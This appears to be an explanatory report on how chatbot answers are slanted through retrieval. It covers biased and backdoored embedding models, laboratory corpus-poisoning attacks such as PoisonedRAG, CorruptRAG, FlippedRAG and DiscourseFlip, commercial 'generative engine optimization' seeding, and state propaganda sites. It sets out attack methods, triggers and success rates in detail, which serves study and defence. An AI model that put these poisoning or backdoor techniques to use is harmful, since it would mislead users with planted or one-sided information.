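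These effects are small and favour the asker's side rather than one party. But a chatbot that rewrote neutral questions in one side's terms would probably retrieve slightly more of that side's articles. Tang and colleagues also found that every retriever ranked the right doctor's answer lower when a health question used features of African American Language, so the choice of embedding model can leave some users with worse sources.

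Some distortions have no political content. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) reports that standard embedding models underrepresent the later parts of long documents. If a page opens with an alarming claim and ends with caveats, searches for the claim would therefore find it more easily than searches for the caveats.

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, changed embedding models on purpose, in order to reduce bias. They fine-tuned 120 versions of a small model so that it preferred, to different degrees, documents about women or documents with conservative views. They then connected a selection of these to six language models and measured the answers on a scale from −1 to +1. For politics, −1 meant that every answer was liberal and +1 that every answer was conservative. The results fitted a straight line:

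answer bias = sensitivity × retrieval bias + model bias + noise

The sensitivity is the share of any change in retrieval bias that carries over to the language model's answers. At zero, the retriever's bias has no effect on the answers, and at one, all of it carries over.

On political questions, Llama 405B scored −0.81 without documents and −0.47 with the original embedding model. It scored zero with an embedding model that returned almost equal numbers of liberal and conservative documents (a retrieval bias of 0.04). That embedding model had 109 million parameters, making Llama about 3,700 times larger. Mistral scored zero only when the embedding model strongly favored conservative documents, with a retrieval bias of 0.53.

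The adjusted embedding models remained good at finding relevant documents. On a standard retrieval benchmark, the original scored 0.526, and the versions that balanced the political answers scored between 0.481 and 0.526. An operator's usual quality checks might therefore miss the change. Kim and colleagues wanted to remove bias, but someone with other aims could use the same method to train past the balanced point.

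The political result has limits. The system retrieved only one document per question, and the model had to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement, a choice real users seldom ask for. Sensitivity was also lower for politics than for the gender of the famous people the models named. In some cases the language model's own bias was so strong, and its sensitivity so low, that no embedding model could balance the answers.

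### Backdoored retrievers

Kim's embedding models had the same preference on every relevant question, so a tester could find it by asking enough of them. A backdoored retriever, by contrast, behaves normally until a query contains a particular feature, called a trigger, and then returns passages that the attacker has planted. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes a laboratory version triggered by grammatical errors. The attack often succeeded when queries contained errors, although the planted passages made up only 0.048% of the corpus. Almost none of these passages appeared in the top results for error-free queries.

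Ordinary users would set off such a trigger without knowing it, while a tester who typed careful sentences would see nothing wrong. The attacker needs to control the retriever's training and get passages into the corpus. An operator can easily do both, so it could use the backdoor to slant its own product, but a plain ranking boost would take far less work.

Backdoors are more of a danger to operators who use somebody else's embedding model. *DisarmRAG* (2025) argues that an attacker could publish a tampered model and promote it until other developers adopted it. Safe file formats protect against hidden programs in a download, but they don't reveal biases trained into the weights. An operator could then unknowingly run a slanted chatbot, and publishing its source list and ranking settings would not expose the problem.

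### The case for curation

Leaving source selection to open web search can also have drawbacks, as a test from Iceland shows. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, studied Evrópuvefurinn, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland was preparing for a referendum on 29 August 2026 on whether to resume membership talks, and the university wanted to check the service before reopening it.

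The researchers prepared 287 questions about the debate. One of Google's Gemini models answered each question twice, first from a curated corpus of about 670 articles experts wrote for the service, and then from its own web searches. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged sources they considered unfit.

| | Curated corpus | Open web search |
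|---|---|---|
| Reviewed answers with a flagged source | 6% (16 of 262) | 35% (65 of 187) |
| Evaluations saying that the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Publishable with minor edits, where the answer addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The comparison in the first row favors the curated articles. Editors had already approved them, so the reviewers could flag them only for being out of date, but could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The web result is still worrying on its own, because 87 of the 110 flags on web pages were for untrustworthiness, and the most common complaints concerned partisan outlets and opinion pieces. Web answers with flagged sources read about as well as the others, so a reader could not have spotted them by their style.

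The curated corpus had a different weakness. Its articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and often had nothing on the current debate. In those cases the model usually responded that the information was missing. A slanted corpus would not necessarily produce such warnings, because it would contain plenty of material on the question, all from one side.

The web search prompt included an instruction to prefer a list of trusted domains and avoid blogs and partisan sites. To test the list, the researchers ran all the questions again with and without it. Listed domains received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it. A preference in the prompt is evidently a weak way to control sources, whether the operator wants to improve them or slant them. An enforced filter would have kept out all other domains but left some questions unanswered.

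One result from the study should make people careful about inferring a hidden list from citations. The original web answers never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and its most widely used news source, so an outsider might reasonably have suspected a ban. In later runs with the same model and search tool, RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it. The researchers had changed the model's format for reporting citations and a few days had passed, but they couldn't say which caused the difference.

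Einarsson and colleagues warn that limiting public services to approved sources would concentrate editorial power in whoever maintains the list. They would rather see services show where their answers come from, or let users choose the domains. Iceland's foreign ministry funded Evrópuvefurinn during a referendum that the government had proposed. The service is editorially independent and the ministry had no part in the evaluation, but a less independent body could use the same kind of corpus to favour one side. Checking the sources one at a time might not reveal this because, as the researchers point out, every source can pass inspection while the answer as a whole presents only one side.

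## Planted documents in laboratory tests

People without access to a chatbot's settings can still steer it toward a chosen answer or opinion by inserting documents into its retrieval corpus. Researchers call this corpus poisoning. It leaves the retriever, the model and the operator's instructions unchanged, unlike an attack that uses a backdoored retriever. Since 2024, security researchers have measured how many planted documents such an attack needs and how often it works, first with false facts and later with opinions.

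### Two conditions for a planted text

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, described the attack on which much of the later work builds. The attacker picks a question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook". Each planted text then has to meet two conditions. The retriever must place it in the top-k for that question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the false answer after reading it (the generation condition). Roughly,

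P(false answer) ≈ P(text reaches the top-k) × P(false answer | text reaches the top-k)

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will rank very high but give the model no information, while a persuasive text that doesn't resemble the question may never reach the model. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each text one part that resembled the question and another that supported the false answer.

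The tests used two Wikipedia corpora, of 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts, and a corpus of 8.8 million texts from web pages. For each corpus, the researchers chose 100 factual questions and planted five texts per question. The system passed the top five passages to the model. In the harder version of the test, the attacker could not see the corpus, the retriever or the model. Google's PaLM 2 still gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions for the three corpora, respectively. Without planted texts, the system had answered between 70% and 83% of the questions correctly. Knowing the retriever's weights did not raise the attacker's success rates against PaLM 2, which were then 97%, 94% and 90%.

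Five planted texts among 2.7 million can change an answer because the model reads only the few passages retrieved for the question. In the first corpus, 96% of those passages were planted. When the researchers raised k, the number of passages retrieved, above five, the model received more genuine passages and the attack succeeded less often.

They also tried texts that met only one of the conditions. These are the results for the first corpus, which goes with a question set called Natural Questions:

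| Planted text | Planted passages among the five the model read | How often the model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Text computed to sway the model, with no regard to retrieval | 0% | 2% |
| A false passage, without the part that resembles the question | 48% | 69% |
| A false passage with that part (PoisonedRAG) | 96% | 97% |

The false passages in the third row are the closest to ordinary misinformation. They were not tuned for the retriever, but they often succeeded because they were about the right subject. On the second corpus, similar passages filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time.

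### One text instead of five

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that few attackers could plant five texts per question. They examined the top five retrieved passages for 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that most questions had fewer than three relevant passages. Five planted texts easily outnumber these, but planting five takes more effort than planting one and is more likely to be noticed. The researchers' own attack, CorruptRAG, uses a single text per question.

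A single planted text competes with the genuine passages around it, so it must lead the model to discount them. CorruptRAG does this by presenting the correct answer as outdated, because models tend to favor recent information. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer, which is usually easy to find, but needs no access to the corpus, the retriever or the model. This approach presumably works best on questions whose answers change over time.

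CorruptRAG has two versions. The plain version affects little beyond the exact question it targets. In the researchers' example, a text aimed at "What century do we live in?" does not change the answer to "Are we living in the 19th century?" In the second version, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose so that the falsehood carries over to related questions. Zhang and colleagues report that CorruptRAG succeeded more often than existing attacks in tests on three sets of questions.

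### Thirteen attacks under common conditions

Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own models and scoring. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of CorruptRAG's creators, later built a common test in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They ran 13 attacks on five standard question sets and on two expanded versions of each, which had more passages supporting the correct answer. The table shows the share of questions on which each of three attacks produced the attacker's answer, using the smaller expanded version of each set.

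| Attack | Natural Questions | Natural Questions, expanded | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 81% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG, plain version | 89% | 14% | 100% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88% | 50% | 99% | 47% |

Adding correct passages weakened these attacks more than most purpose-built defences did. On the expanded Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's texts still made up about half of the text given to the model, but the model gave the false answer only 11% of the time. This supports the objection that PoisonedRAG depends on outnumbering correct passages. It also means that answers to well-documented questions are much harder to poison than answers to obscure ones.

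The benchmark's written summary says the plain version of CorruptRAG held up on the expanded sets, but the results show that the rewritten version did. On the original Natural Questions, the rewritten texts had a retrieval score of 0.95 out of 1, which implies that nearly every passage the model read was planted. A single text can't fill several places, so the researchers seem to have planted several per question. If so, the benchmark doesn't show how well one text works alone.

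Fetching more passages did not help the attacker on the expanded sets. The system retrieved more planted texts, but the extra correct texts seem to have offset them. Attacks were also less effective in multi-turn conversations, and much less effective when the system decided whether to search. Commercial chatbots have both features. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the strongest models they tried remained vulnerable to planted text, and none of the seven defences in the benchmark gave reliable protection.

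### Moving opinions with real arguments

All these attacks are meant to suppress a correct answer. A controversial question may not have one, and a planted document can favour one side without containing anything false.

*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the group's 2024 work on abortion and other controversies. As in that work, the attacker can doctor a few documents but can't see or change the rest of the system. The attacker can also ask it any number of questions, and knows which topics users will ask about. The researchers collected the passages that their test system retrieved and used them to train a small model to imitate the retriever's preferences. They then used this model to find short additions that would raise the rank of documents arguing for the chosen side. They took the arguments in those documents from ProCon.org and left them unchanged.

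The corpus held about 500,000 documents. For each of 30 controversial topics, the researchers altered between three and ten documents, and the system passed the top three passages to the model. Another language model then scored each answer as 0 (opposed), 1 (neutral) or 2 (supportive). From these scores the team calculated

share moved = answers whose score moved towards the chosen side / all answers

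average shift = average change in score towards the chosen side

In one example, the system strongly opposed corporal punishment in schools before the attack and supported it afterwards. Overall, between 40% and 50% of answers moved towards the chosen side, and some moved away from it. The average shift was about 0.46 points, or 23% of the distance from fully opposed to fully supportive. The paper's abstract describes a "50% directional shift", which is easy to misread as the size of the change.

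The result also depended on the retriever. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the newest of the four, 30% to 40% of answers moved, and the average shift was between 0.23 and 0.37. Chance accounts for part of any such figure. When the researchers asked the same questions twice without planting any documents, 7% to 10% of answers moved.

PoisonedRAG, adapted to push opinions, did about as well as FlippedRAG or better, moving 57% of answers towards support and 67% towards opposition. FlippedRAG moved 53% towards opposition and either 53% or 63% towards support, as the paper's tables give different figures. But PoisonedRAG's texts looked far more like spam. A spam filter strict enough to flag 7% of untouched documents caught 98% of them and 25% of FlippedRAG's. An attacker who makes only small changes to a genuine document, as FlippedRAG does, loses some influence but is much harder to catch.

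Chen and colleagues also tested 54 people. Half used a question-answering service with a clean corpus, and the other half used it after the attack. All then rated three proposals from 1 (strong opposition) to 7 (strong support).

| Topic | Direction of the attack | Clean service | Poisoned service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | Towards support | 4.88 | 5.55 |
| Corporate income tax | Towards opposition | 3.59 | 2.70 |
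| Medical aid in dying | Towards opposition | 4.70 | 2.66 |

All three differences were statistically significant and averaged about 20% of the scale, but with 27 people in each group, their sizes are uncertain. The researchers asked for opinions only after people had used the service, so the groups may have differed beforehand. They did not measure whether the effect lasted.

### Spreading the slant over related questions

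FlippedRAG prepares its documents for one question at a time. Topic-FlipRAG (2025), from the same research group, aims each planted document at a set of similar questions on one topic. Like FlippedRAG, it treats the system as a black box and uses an imitation of the retriever.

*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) goes further, with an attack that targets the questions surrounding a topic. Someone who wants people to believe, or doubt, that there is an AI bubble could try to influence answers about Microsoft's shares and the dot-com crash without touching answers about the bubble itself. Many users would reach the topic through these related questions, and anyone who checked only the question about the bubble might find nothing odd.

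The attacker in this study can plant ten documents per topic, with limits on each document's length and how far it may depart from the original text. As before, the attacker can't see the retriever or the model. The researchers chose 40 topics in politics, sport, entertainment and society, partly from Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages and partly from ProCon.org. They wrote 5,843 questions, averaging 146 per topic. Brave's search engine supplied up to 100 passages for each question, which became a fixed corpus of about 679,000 pieces of text. The model read the top five. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2, as in *FlippedRAG*.

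Gong and colleagues ran Topic-FlipRAG on the same questions for comparison. These results are for the model Llama 3.1, when the attacks tried to turn answers against the topic:

| Retriever | Attack | Questions on which a planted text reached the model | Answers that moved towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | Topic-FlipRAG | 24.1% | 12.8% |
| BGE | DiscourseFlip | 38.6% | 32.5% |
| DPR | Topic-FlipRAG | 8.1% | 6.7% |
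| DPR | DiscourseFlip | 21.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Topic-FlipRAG | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | DiscourseFlip | 13.4% | 13.7% |

With BGE, ten documents moved roughly 47 answers per topic. When DiscourseFlip pushed answers towards support instead, it moved 27.1% of them. The paper reports an average score change of 25.6% towards opposition and 16.7% towards support, compared with 11.4% and 4.8% for Topic-FlipRAG.

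With Qwen3-Embedding as the retriever, Topic-FlipRAG's texts reached the model on 1.0% of questions, but 4.6% of answers counted as moved. A document that the model never reads can't change its answer, so about four points of that figure must come from noise in the answers or the scoring. DiscourseFlip's 13.7% with the same retriever probably includes a similar amount of noise.

The comparison may also be unfair to Topic-FlipRAG, because the attack was designed for sets of similar questions and Gong and colleagues divided the questions among its documents at random. In another of the paper's tables, Topic-FlipRAG moved 20.3% of answers in the BGE test, rather than 12.8%. DiscourseFlip leads on either figure, but the discrepancy makes the size of its lead less certain.

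The paper lists 6.8 planted documents per 100 questions for DiscourseFlip, 23.8 for Topic-FlipRAG and 500 for FlippedRAG. The DiscourseFlip figure matches ten documents divided by 146 questions, so it appears to count all the questions the attack targeted. In the BGE tests, DiscourseFlip needed between 21 and 25 documents for every 100 answers that shifted.

Success also varied by subject. When the attack used BGE and tried to turn answers against the topic, it moved 47% of answers on sport and 28% on politics. The researchers suggest that planted documents could dominate more easily in sport because the corpus was smaller. This explanation fits the benchmark's finding about well-documented questions.

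The human test involved 81 students and two topics, Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. One group used a clean system and another a poisoned one, with four rounds of questions on each topic. This time the researchers measured opinions before and after. Opinions stayed largely stable in the clean group, while 52% of the poisoned group moved in the intended direction. The average shift was about 23% of the scale on each topic.

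A third group used the poisoned system and was asked to look for signs of manipulation. Only 22% correctly named Biden as the target, and 7% named James. Gong and colleagues take this as evidence of strong camouflage, but their figure for undetected manipulation includes people who suspected something but named the wrong target. On the Biden questions, 52% suspected manipulation but named the wrong target, and only 26% thought the answers were normal. Nobody was asked to look for manipulation in the clean system, so there is no way to tell how much of this suspicion came from being asked to look.

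### Why opinions matter more for a loyalty

A secret loyalty is an AI system's undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of one actor, called its principal. Planting a single false fact has a much narrower effect. It changes the answer to one question or a few closely related ones, and it can embarrass the principal if anyone checks. Much of what a government or company might want from a chatbot isn't a matter of fact, such as convincing users that its policies are reasonable, however they phrase the question. A modest bias across a hundred related questions comes closer to that goal than a single factual error, such as the wrong name for a chief executive.

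Such a lean is also harder to flag because, as with omissions, there is no single correct answer to check against. A checker must know what the system would have said without the planted documents. The researchers knew this because they ran every question before and after the attack, but an outsider usually sees only the later answers. An outsider who asked the chatbot all 146 questions on a topic could notice that its answers lean one way, but would still have to show that honest sources don't lean the same way.

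RobustRAG, a defence against planted documents, has the model answer from each passage separately and then keeps the points that recur. Chen and colleagues report that it limits attacks on factual questions to a success rate of about 5%, but that FlippedRAG, which targets opinions, still shifted 40% to 47% of answers. They explain that a false fact usually depends on one specific wrong answer, which the defence can outvote, while an opinion is spread over many words and arguments. If most of the retrieved passages lean the same way, a vote among them may even strengthen the slant.

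Protecting only the sensitive topic also leaves the model open to manipulation. When Gong and colleagues instructed the model to stay neutral on the target topic, DiscourseFlip still shifted about 60% as many answers as it had without the instruction. Many of its questions were about neighbouring subjects and did not trigger the instruction.

### How the tests differ from live search

None of these five papers describes planting a document in a deployed product. Zou and colleagues call some of their tests real-world applications, but they built the chatbot themselves from the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Their attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions put to that chatbot. The success rate was lower, between 52% and 72%, against an open-source agent, a program that can search several times before it answers.

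Chen and colleagues came closer to testing an attack on a commercial product. In March 2025 they found that they could make ChatGPT reproduce passages from the pages it had just retrieved. An attacker could use such output to learn what the retriever prefers, so the first stage of FlippedRAG looks feasible against a real product. The researchers carried out the other stages only on their own system. Planting slanted pages for a public chatbot to find would have affected people who hadn't agreed to take part, which may be one reason they stopped there.

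All of these attacks start with the planted text already in the corpus. To show that planting text is possible, Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles. That estimate comes from a study of training datasets, and it doesn't show whether an edit would survive long enough for a chatbot's live search to find it. On the open web, a search engine also has to crawl a new page, index it and rank it above established sites.

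*DiscourseFlip* seems to come closest to live search, because its corpus came from Brave's search results. But the researchers inserted their own documents after saving those results, so Brave never ranked the planted ones. A page's rank then depended only on how close its text was to the question, and not on other factors such as the site's reputation.

Chatbots also rewrite the user's question before they search, but most of these attacks are designed for a particular wording. Several teams tested the effect of this by paraphrasing the questions. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on the first corpus and from 91% to 79% on the third. The share of answers that FlippedRAG moved fell from 63% to 40%. Rewriting weakens the attacks but does not stop them, though a chatbot that splits one question into several searches would change the wording more than these tests did.

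The choice of models is another weakness of these tests. *PoisonedRAG* used PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Llama 2, among others, and *FlippedRAG* relied on small open models such as Llama 3 8B. Yang and colleagues' search tests showed that newer models resist false facts better, but that is weak evidence of how they handle true, one-sided arguments. Neither *FlippedRAG* nor *DiscourseFlip* tested its attack on a leading commercial model.

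Gong and colleagues also made the models in *DiscourseFlip* unusually compliant by using versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 modified to remove their refusals, and by instructing them to treat the retrieved text as the absolute truth. Jeripity Venkata's tests showed how much such an instruction weakens a model's resistance, so *DiscourseFlip*'s results probably overstate the effect the same documents would have on a chatbot that was free to use its own knowledge.

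These limits apply mostly to outsiders. Someone who works for the operator, or who maintains a company's private document store, can insert a text directly without having to get a website ranked by a search engine. They may also know the retriever and the model's instructions. Closed corpora are often small, with only a few passages on any one question, and the benchmark results suggest that planted texts do best under those conditions. The laboratory results are therefore a better guide to what an insider could do than to what an outsider could achieve by publishing web pages.

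## Commercial seeding and questions with few reliable sources

Outsiders can get commercial chatbots to use their pages in answers, at least on obscure subjects. In early 2026, a BBC journalist publicly demonstrated this with one page, and a demonstration on Chinese state television used 13.

### The hot-dog ranking

In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a nonexistent South Dakota championship. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account of the result. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews (the AI answers above Google's search results) were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it wasn't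 satire, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously.

The account doesn't explain why Claude did better. Claude may not have searched, its search index may not have included the page, or it may have retrieved the page and treated it as unreliable. Only the last explanation would suggest that it could resist other planted pages.

The chatbots in the test almost certainly found the page by searching, not through training data as Schneier's title suggests. A day is too short for a developer to train and release a model that has learned from a new page. An operator can therefore fix such an answer by removing the page from its search results, without retraining the model.

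### The Apollo-9 wristband

Every 15 March, China Central Television (CCTV) broadcasts an evening programme that exposes companies that cheat consumers. In 2026, one segment showed an industry insider making up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery life. He used Liqing GEO, a program he had bought on a shopping site, to write more than a dozen promotional articles about the device. Huanqiu reprinted CCTV's account under the title *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*.

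| What he published | What he then asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 articles | What is the Apollo-9 like? | Two hours later, one chatbot repeated the invented features and said the wristband suited older people and health enthusiasts |
| 11 more over three days, posing as expert reviews, industry rankings and a user's review | Which smart health wristband do you recommend? | Two chatbots listed the Apollo-9 near the top |

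Some reports make the second result look faster than it was. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, says two chatbots recommended the wristband within hours of the articles going online. CCTV didn't name the chatbots or say how many it tried or how often it asked, so the segment shows that the method can work but not how often.

### Data voids

A data void is a query for which few reliable pages exist, so that a handful of planted pages can fill the results. Suppose somebody plants *m* pages, *g* genuine pages rank above all of them, and the model reads the top *k*. Then

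planted pages that reach the model = min(m, max(0, k − g))

With k = 5, both of the first Apollo-9 articles would reach the model, because nobody else had written about a product that didn't exist (g = 0). If five genuine pages outrank the planted ones, no planted page reaches the model, and publishing a hundred more of the same quality wouldn't help. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that chatbots handle a question about Plato's main ideas well, since a huge number of sources agree on the answer. Laboratory attacks also became much weaker when researchers added correct passages to the corpus.

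Data voids are common on subjects that few people care about. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's chart of search interest in Germain's topic was a flat line, so nobody had much reason to write a competing page. Some researchers also use data voids to explain why Russian propaganda turns up in chatbot answers.

The second Apollo-9 question is harder to explain this way, because plenty of pages discuss real wristbands. But a list of recommendations has room for several products, so the planted pages needed only some of the top-k places. Many of the competing pages may also have been promotional, leaving few independent reviews to outrank the fakes. This would help explain why an obscure liquor brand appeared in several chatbots' top-ten lists after claiming on small websites to have beaten Moutai, China's best-known spirit, as Beijing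 Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes.

### What happened when reporters filled the void

The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* reports that some users still received recommendations for the Apollo-9 wristband a day after the broadcast, but within about a week most chatbots were answering that it wasn't real. By then, the chatbots could also retrieve news reports about the hoax, which may explain the change. The companies may also have corrected the answers by hand, and the published accounts don't distinguish between the two explanations.

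The hot-dog ranking followed a similar course, though less neatly. By 25 February, an anonymous commenter on Schneier's blog was quoting a Grok answer that called Germain's article deliberately fake and listed the press coverage. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page with herself as champion, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thought his BBC article and a few blog posts had strengthened his position in search, even though the BBC article said the ranking was false. Debunking a claim adds pages about it, and a model may mistake those pages for support.

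Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police officers who hula-hoop. When his interviewer at Scientific American typed the topic into Google during their conversation, AI Overviews presented the officers as real. Some of the hot-dog answers had been corrected by then, but Google still relied on the same kind of page for another subject.

### Generative engine optimization

Liqing GEO is named after generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of shaping web content so that AI answers mention or favour it. GEO is the successor to search engine optimization, which tries to raise a page's rank in ordinary search results. The term comes from a research paper that first circulated in 2023. Qianxin's *2026 天枢杯青少年人工智能安全创新大赛 赛题一*, a study pack for a student competition, calls the paper the field's founding work and dates its formal publication to 2024.

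Much of GEO is unobjectionable. If a manufacturer's website, press releases and manuals list three different battery capacities, chatbots will give muddled answers, and correcting the discrepancy helps everyone. Publishing test reports and technical documents provides models with more reliable material to retrieve than gossip. According to Beijing Youth Daily, smaller brands have a particular reason to do this because they can't afford big advertising campaigns and chatbots seldom mention them unprompted.

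In China the service is cheap enough for small firms. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, cites prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get any of them into the top three on any platform. Nobody seems to know how big the trade is. The Star quotes an estimate of almost 35 billion yuan for 2025 from the research firm iiMedia, while Analysys' *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026) puts the market at 250 million yuan. The first figure is 140 times the second, so the two firms are either counting different things or guessing.

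### Measuring what raises visibility

An employee of one GEO company told Beijing Youth Daily that it pays for articles on news websites, which it believes models treat as more reliable, and posts in bulk on self-publishing accounts because they are cheaper. Both practices fit the 2026 experiments in which models preferred well-known outlets and gave extra weight to repeated text. Germain cited an unnamed study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, cited a company blog post that ranked the company itself first in about 44% of cases. That suggests ChatGPT often retrieves self-written rankings, but without knowing how many such pages exist, it's impossible to say whether the format helps.

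Measurement is difficult because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a brand appears in a true share *p* of answers and a tester asks *n* times, the measured share has a standard deviation, or typical error, of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

China's advertising industry published a voluntary GEO standard in September 2026 that requires at least 30 runs for each figure a vendor reports. Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* reproduces the standard's error estimates. For a brand that appears in half of all answers, they compare with the formula as follows:

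| Number of runs | Typical error by the formula | Typical error in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 24 points |
| 30 | 9 points | 8 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 2 points |

The standard's last figure is too optimistic, as Search Engine Journal also points out. With five runs, a brand that appears in half of all answers will show up once or not at all in about 19% of tests. A vendor could easily mistake this chance variation for success. Beijing Youth Daily describes vendors who ask a chatbot about a client's market before and after the work, and count the job as done if the brand is missing the first time and present the second. If they asked once each time, a brand that already appeared in 20% of answers would pass 16% of the time even if the vendor did nothing.

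The standard also excludes questions that name the brand, since the answer will nearly always mention it. Under this rule, CCTV's first Apollo-9 question wouldn't count as a measure of visibility, but the second one would.

### Where marketing becomes deception

In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, Chen and Zhu (2026), competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue that a company may publish true, checkable information about itself as often as it likes, but that invented rankings, scores and expert reviews are false advertising under existing Chinese law. In their view, the authorities don't need to prove that a chatbot repeated the claims or that anyone believed them, though such evidence may affect the penalty. By this standard, the claims about Apollo-9 would clearly have been false advertising if someone had tried to sell it.

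Chen and Zhu find it harder to judge a vendor that floods the web with statements that are each more or less true but together one-sided. Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes judging GEO by truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. Transparency seems the most useful when no single statement is false. The Star mentions a boiler maker in Qingdao that bought a six-month package and came top when users asked chatbots to recommend a boiler. The method was to post AI-written articles from thousands of accounts. The boilers are real, and the articles may have been accurate, but posting from so many accounts makes one company's advertising look like the opinion of many people.

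A company that ranks itself first on its own blog is in a different position, because anyone who reads the page can see who wrote it. But people who see the ranking in a chatbot's answer may not know where it came from. Xie Yongjiang, a law professor in Beijing, calls GEO a form of stealth advertising for this reason, since Chinese law requires advertisements to be recognisable. With the self-ranking blog, some of the fault lies with the chatbot for leaving out who wrote the page.

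GEO can also shape what investors read. An AI-generated summary of a Caixin Global article describes vendors who meet listed companies before their earnings come out and publish each company's preferred account on sites that chatbots search. For roughly 50,000 yuan a quarter, the vendors reportedly guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot about the results will see that account. This is only a sales promise, and under the September standard, vendors should not promise absolute control over a model's output. But the timing makes sense, because new results are a data void until independent analysts write about them.

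### Responses from regulators and search companies

China had no rules specific to GEO when the programme aired. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Regulating AI Marketing In China* (2026) lists laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights that already cover most of the abuses. The internet regulator has since targeted "AI data poisoning" in an enforcement campaign, but by June Beijing Youth Daily found that the trade had survived and that the exposé had made it better known. Vendors had mostly changed their wording and now offered to improve the "accuracy" of what models say about a brand. A former prosecutor told the newspaper that cases had been relatively few so far, partly because local officials were still learning what GEO was.

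In their first replies, ByteDance said that such systems hadn't affected its chatbot Doubao, and Alibaba said that the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected. Alibaba's reply doesn't address the problem, because planted pages change a model's input and can leave its reasoning unchanged. Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it.

Some Chinese companies have since described specific measures. According to the Caixin summary, Tencent's Yuanbao has several layers of filtering and Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature. An official of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek now sorts its sources into tiers. Government sites, central state media, reports from authoritative institutions and brands' registered websites come first. Licensed local and trade media serve as supporting evidence, and self-publishing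 accounts without a news licence count as high-risk. On 17 October DeepSeek opened its own search service to developers and said it would filter out GEO manipulation. Xunkong (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, welcomes this but notes that the announcement doesn't mean the filter can recognise every manipulation.

Source tiers would probably have caught the Apollo-9 articles, which came from self-publishing accounts. They would be less effective against a company that praises itself on its registered website, or against articles that a vendor has paid a licensed news site to carry. They also favour the Chinese state, whose own outlets are in the top tier. Some journalists and academics want to go further and have the internet regulator draw up a list of approved sources for AI models. The China Media Project argues that the official alarm over "AI poisoning" responds to a real harm to consumers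 but also serves the Communist Party's wish to control what AI models tell people. An approved list would make it harder to advertise a wristband that doesn't exist, but it would also let the regulator decide which news organisations chatbots may use as sources.

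## State-funded websites written for chatbots

Governments also publish pages for chatbots to find. Researchers and reporters have documented two such campaigns in some detail: the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, and about ten sites that the American firm Clock Tower X runs for Israel. Clock Tower X's contract mentions influencing chatbots as one of its aims. Researchers have had to infer the Pravda network's aim, and they disagree about how much its pages have changed chatbots' answers.

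### The Pravda network

The Pravda sites do little reporting of their own. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) describes them as mostly gathering material from pro-Kremlin sources and translating it in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, counted about 150 sites in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that they publish at least 3.6 million articles a year, or roughly 10,000 a day.

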